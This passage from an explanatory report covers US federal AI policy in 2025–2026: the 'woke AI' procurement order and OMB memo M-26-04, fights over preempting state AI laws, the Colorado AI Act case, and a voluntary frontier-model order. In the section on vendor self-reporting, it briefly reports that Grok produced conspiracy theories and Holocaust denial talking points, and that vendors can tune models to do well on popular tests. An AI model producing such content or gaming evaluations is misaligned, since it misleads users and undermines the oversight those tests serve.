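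Neither recommendation immediately affected any state. An agency can withhold a grant only as far as the law authorizing the grant allows, and the commission cannot override a state law just by identifying a conflict. Trump returned to both ideas in his December 2025 order against state AI laws.

The plan gave NIST several new tasks, including helping to develop AI standards for health care, energy and agriculture. NIST's AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate frontier models and check Chinese models for censorship. In April, Covington had suggested that NIST's absence from the new memoranda could mean a less active role for it in AI policy, though it noted that NIST's work was continuing.

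### The order on "woke AI"

One of the July orders, Executive Order 14319, is titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, restates them:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
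- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of these, which OMB left out. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

Covington mentioned the exception for judgments that a user prompts but not the exception for judgments that a user can readily see. The omission matters to vendors because, under the second exception, a developer might be able to comply by publishing the instructions that shape its model's answers.

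OMB issued memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Agencies had to put the principles into new solicitations for language models immediately. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and include a way for their staff to report answers that violate the principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It does not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there.

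Every vendor must provide at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model;
- a summary document, or "card", on the model, the system or its data, which often covers training, risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

If its planned use calls for it, an agency may ask for more information, such as the model's standing instructions, its content filters, results of political bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. OMB told agencies to avoid demanding highly sensitive data, such as model weights, where practicable.

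Inside Energy & Environment had reported in July that agencies would have to add the new terms to "any new or existing" contract. OMB was more lenient about existing contracts, saying that agencies should amend them where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them.

### Whether vendors can vouch for their own models

M-26-04 relies too heavily on what vendors report about themselves, according to Hickok (2026) in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. OMB did not specify how detailed the cards must be, so vendors can give generic answers. They can also tune their models to do well on popular tests, many of which the AI industry wrote. Users' complaints about answers usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down.

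Hickok's main example is Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that included Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned OMB that Grok had produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. The administration continued to expand its use of Grok.

M-26-04 supplements M-25-22, which already requires agencies to test AI before buying it, as far as practicable. Under M-25-22, contracts must also let agencies evaluate a system regularly, and when agencies do so independently, they must use data they have defined themselves. Hickok acknowledged that M-25-22 requires independent evaluation but objected that M-26-04 does not repeat the requirement. M-26-04 did not need to repeat it, because M-25-22 also covers language models. Agencies must set up their own process for staff to report complaints, but they are not required to set one up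 for the public.

Agencies also have to rely on vendors to some extent, because the neutrality principle forbids developers to build in partisan judgments *intentionally*, and testing a model's answers cannot easily show what its developer intended. Records of how the developer trained and instructed the model are better evidence. Vendors also have a reason to be honest in these records. OMB told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. The same wording could help the government sue a vendor for lying, using the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

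These replies are weaker than they look because M-25-22 lets agencies leave the testing to vendors "when most appropriate", as long as the agencies monitor it closely. The tests are also meant to show that a system is fit for its purpose, which may have little to do with political neutrality.

Hickok's criticism is strongest on existing contracts. xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency, before M-25-22's terms took effect for new solicitations and three months before M-26-04. Unless an agency amends or extends the contract, Grok could remain in government use until about March 2027 without being subject to either memorandum's terms.

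## The order against state AI laws and the review of frontier models

The AI Action Plan only recommended steps against state AI laws. Trump ordered such steps in December 2025, after Republicans had twice failed to get a ban on those laws through Congress.

### Two defeats in Congress

House Republicans made the first attempt in May 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws into their budget bill. Inside Global Tech reported that it would have covered laws imposing requirements on AI and automated decision systems, but not laws promoting AI adoption. Using the budget bill was attractive because the Senate could pass it by a simple majority. But the Senate's Byrd Rule limits such bills to budgetary provisions, and a ban on enforcing state laws does not obviously affect the budget.

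Senate Republicans therefore proposed that states would have to accept the moratorium to receive a share of $500 million in new broadband funds. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled that this version satisfied the Byrd Rule. The ruling surprised Covington, but the firm still doubted that the moratorium would pass.

Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a shorter moratorium with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. It would still have barred state laws that burdened the use of AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, thought the concept of a burden could lead to a lot of litigation, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

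Covington titled its post on the vote *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* (Inside Privacy). The issue did return that fall, when Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but they failed again in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* predicted that the industry would have to concede far more in the next round because AI was becoming less popular with voters.

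### Whether an order can block a state law

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the preemption order, on December 11, 2025. Covington titled its post "President Trump Signs Executive Order to Block State AI Laws". The word "block" describes Trump's aim more accurately than his power, and a client who read only the title might have stopped preparing for a state law that still applied.

In the post, Covington judged that Congress was unlikely to act soon, that the order might increase uncertainty for companies, and that states would generally remain free to legislate.

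The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption effort since the order. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Law firms besides Covington also told clients that the order could not preempt state law by itself. EPIC is right about presidents, but its claim about agencies is slightly too broad, because they can preempt state law by rule where a statute allows it. The order's effect therefore depends on the powers each agency already had.

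### Lawsuits and a list of laws

Trump's order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The Justice Department set it up in January 2026. Under the order, the task force can argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law, that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that it is unlawful for another reason the Attorney General identifies.

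The White House stressed the interstate commerce argument. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate commerce far more than the local benefits justify. AI developers usually offer the same model nationwide, so a California rule can change the model that people in Texas use.

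But the Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A state AI law that treats local and outside developers alike would probably be in a similar position.

The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. Trump told it to include any law that requires AI models to alter truthful outputs, or that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Commerce appears to have missed the deadline. Two of the order's other mechanisms depend on the list, but being on it would not make a law invalid.

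### Broadband money and other grants

The first of these concerns the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet service. Trump told Commerce to make states with listed laws ineligible, as far as the law allows, for "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its networks. These funds came to roughly $20 billion by late 2025, and states had expected to spend them on things like training and equipment.

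The order also told agencies to review their discretionary grants and, where legally possible, to require states either not to pass conflicting AI laws or to agree not to enforce them while receiving the money. This went further than the Action Plan, which asked agencies only to consider a state's AI rules.

A state could object that the statutes that authorize the grants do not allow such conditions. It could also point out that 99 senators voted to remove the moratorium, which was also a condition on broadband money. That vote does not legally prevent Commerce from imposing a condition that an earlier statute allows, but it does make it difficult to argue that Congress wanted this one.

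Even so, a threat to withhold money can work without a court ever approving it, because a governor deciding whether to sign an AI bill has to weigh the possible loss of funds against the cost and uncertainty of suing.

### Disclosure rules and truthful outputs

Within 90 days of Commerce's list, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The chairman would have had to begin by June 9, 2026, if Commerce had met its own deadline.

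The FCC may lack the power to issue such a standard, because Congress gave it authority over communications by wire and radio, and an AI model is not clearly a form of either. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the commission could not broadly preempt state internet rules in an area where it had given up its own power to regulate. A state would probably use the same reasoning to challenge an AI standard.

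Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement by March 11 explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The theory is that a company cannot obey both laws if a state forces its model to mislead users. The FTC missed the deadline and reportedly published a proposal only in July 2026.

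A policy statement is weaker than a rule because it gives the FTC's reading of the law but does not bind courts. The theory also fits few state laws. Suppose a state requires an employer to check whether its hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants. The software's score predicts how an applicant will perform, and adjusting a biased prediction does not necessarily make it less truthful. Even if it did, the employer could avoid deceiving anyone by explaining how it calculated the score.

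The FTC has used its consumer protection powers to investigate AI companies. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on their safeguards, recent security incidents and marketing, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Colorado's AI Act as a test case

Colorado's AI Act was the only state law that Trump singled out in the order. The state passed it in 2024 and later postponed its effective date to June 30, 2026. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care.

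The order warned that the Act might force models to give false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The quotation omits the word "unlawful," which comes before this phrase in the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination. The Act was therefore aimed at discrimination that other laws already prohibited.

xAI sued to stop the Act in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. The department did not rely on interstate commerce. It argued that the Act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, for two related reasons:

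- Companies would have to guard against unintended differences in outcomes between groups, which could push them to treat people differently by race or sex.
- The Act exempted AI used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, so in the department's view it permitted some discrimination while punishing other kinds.

The second reason is probably stronger, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023. But a court that agreed with it could strike down the exemption and leave the rest of the Act in force.

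The choice of argument matters for other states because a win on interstate commerce could have threatened almost any state law on AI models, including the safety laws in California and New York. An equal protection win would mainly threaten laws about discrimination and would be little use against a law that requires developers to publish safety plans.

No court decided the question. A stay suspended the Act on April 27, and on May 14 Colorado replaced it with a narrower law that relies more on telling people when automated tools affect decisions about them. The administration got much of what it wanted, but its order was not the only cause. Governor Jared Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original Act, and legislators had delayed it months before the order.

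Companies faced the uncertainty Covington had warned about. While they were preparing for June 30, the federal government joined a lawsuit, a court put the Act on hold and the state replaced it, all within three weeks.

States continued to legislate, as Covington had expected. Illinois enacted a safety law for frontier models on July 6, 2026. Inside Global Tech (2026) reported that it applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used in 2023. Unlike the similar laws in California and New York, it also requires outside audits. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed more than 20 AI bills in late September, by Covington's count. He separately signed limits on employers' use of AI to discipline and fire workers.

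### The search for a federal statute

Finally, the order directed Trump's advisers to draft a legislative proposal for Congress that would set a national framework and preempt conflicting state laws. The proposal would not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state's own purchase and use of AI, and the advisers could add other exceptions. These exceptions apply only to the proposed statute, so the task force could still sue over a state's child safety law.

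The White House published its framework in March 2026, asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when other people misuse their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. Congress would leave oversight to existing agencies rather than create a new AI regulator.

Covington discussed the framework together with a draft bill from Blackburn and described both as comprehensive approaches to centralizing AI regulation. The two differed on how much to regulate, since Blackburn wanted to put a duty of care on AI developers and the White House mainly wanted fewer rules.

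On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required frontier developers to disclose information and reduce risks, while preempting many state rules for those developers. Covington analyzed the reaction in a post that PYMNTS's *Bipartisan AI Bill Is Getting Preempted by Bipartisan Resistance* dates to July 6. Many House Democrats thought the draft preempted too much, while many Republicans thought it preempted too little because states could still regulate companies that use AI.

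Covington called this a "preemption impasse", which seems right. Narrowing the preemption to satisfy Democrats would lose more Republicans, and widening it would do the reverse. Stronger federal safety rules might win over some Democrats but could lose the support of those who wanted preemption in order to reduce regulation.

Later proposals concentrated on frontier models. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing them, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). It appears to be the bill that *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described as requiring transparency, incident reports and outside audits. None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts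 that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

In October Anthropic privately circulated a draft that would preempt some state laws, including California's frontier safety act. In return, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model only if it created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as a cyberattack. Lau and colleagues reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said it would revise the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds.

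Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and will take control of both chambers in January 2027. They will be able to stop a bill that only preempts state laws. To pass their own bill, they will usually need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and then Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

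Democrats also won attorney general offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general and to prepare for more congressional investigations. A year after the preemption order, companies still had to follow state law.

### The June 2026 order on frontier models

Trump took a voluntary approach to the most capable models. He rejected a draft order hours before he was due to sign it on May 21, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, and signed a scaled-back version on June 2, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

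Executive Order 14409 gave agencies until August 1 to design a framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explained that developers may give officials access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no power to require licenses, permits or approval before release.

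| | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| What developers provide | Reports on training, security and tests | Access to the model |
| When | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release |
| Testing | Companies report their own results | National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks |

Officials can learn more from using a model than from reading a report about it, but a developer can now refuse to let them use it. Officials may also learn of a dangerous model only after it is finished.

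The order also led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse launched on July 14 for sharing reports of software flaws found with AI. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) advised companies that develop or rely on software to watch for changing expectations. A month later the government narrowed Gold Eagle to sorting reports and removing duplicates for an existing system, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

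On September 29, the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in which they promised internal controls and outside auditors. In October, Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.
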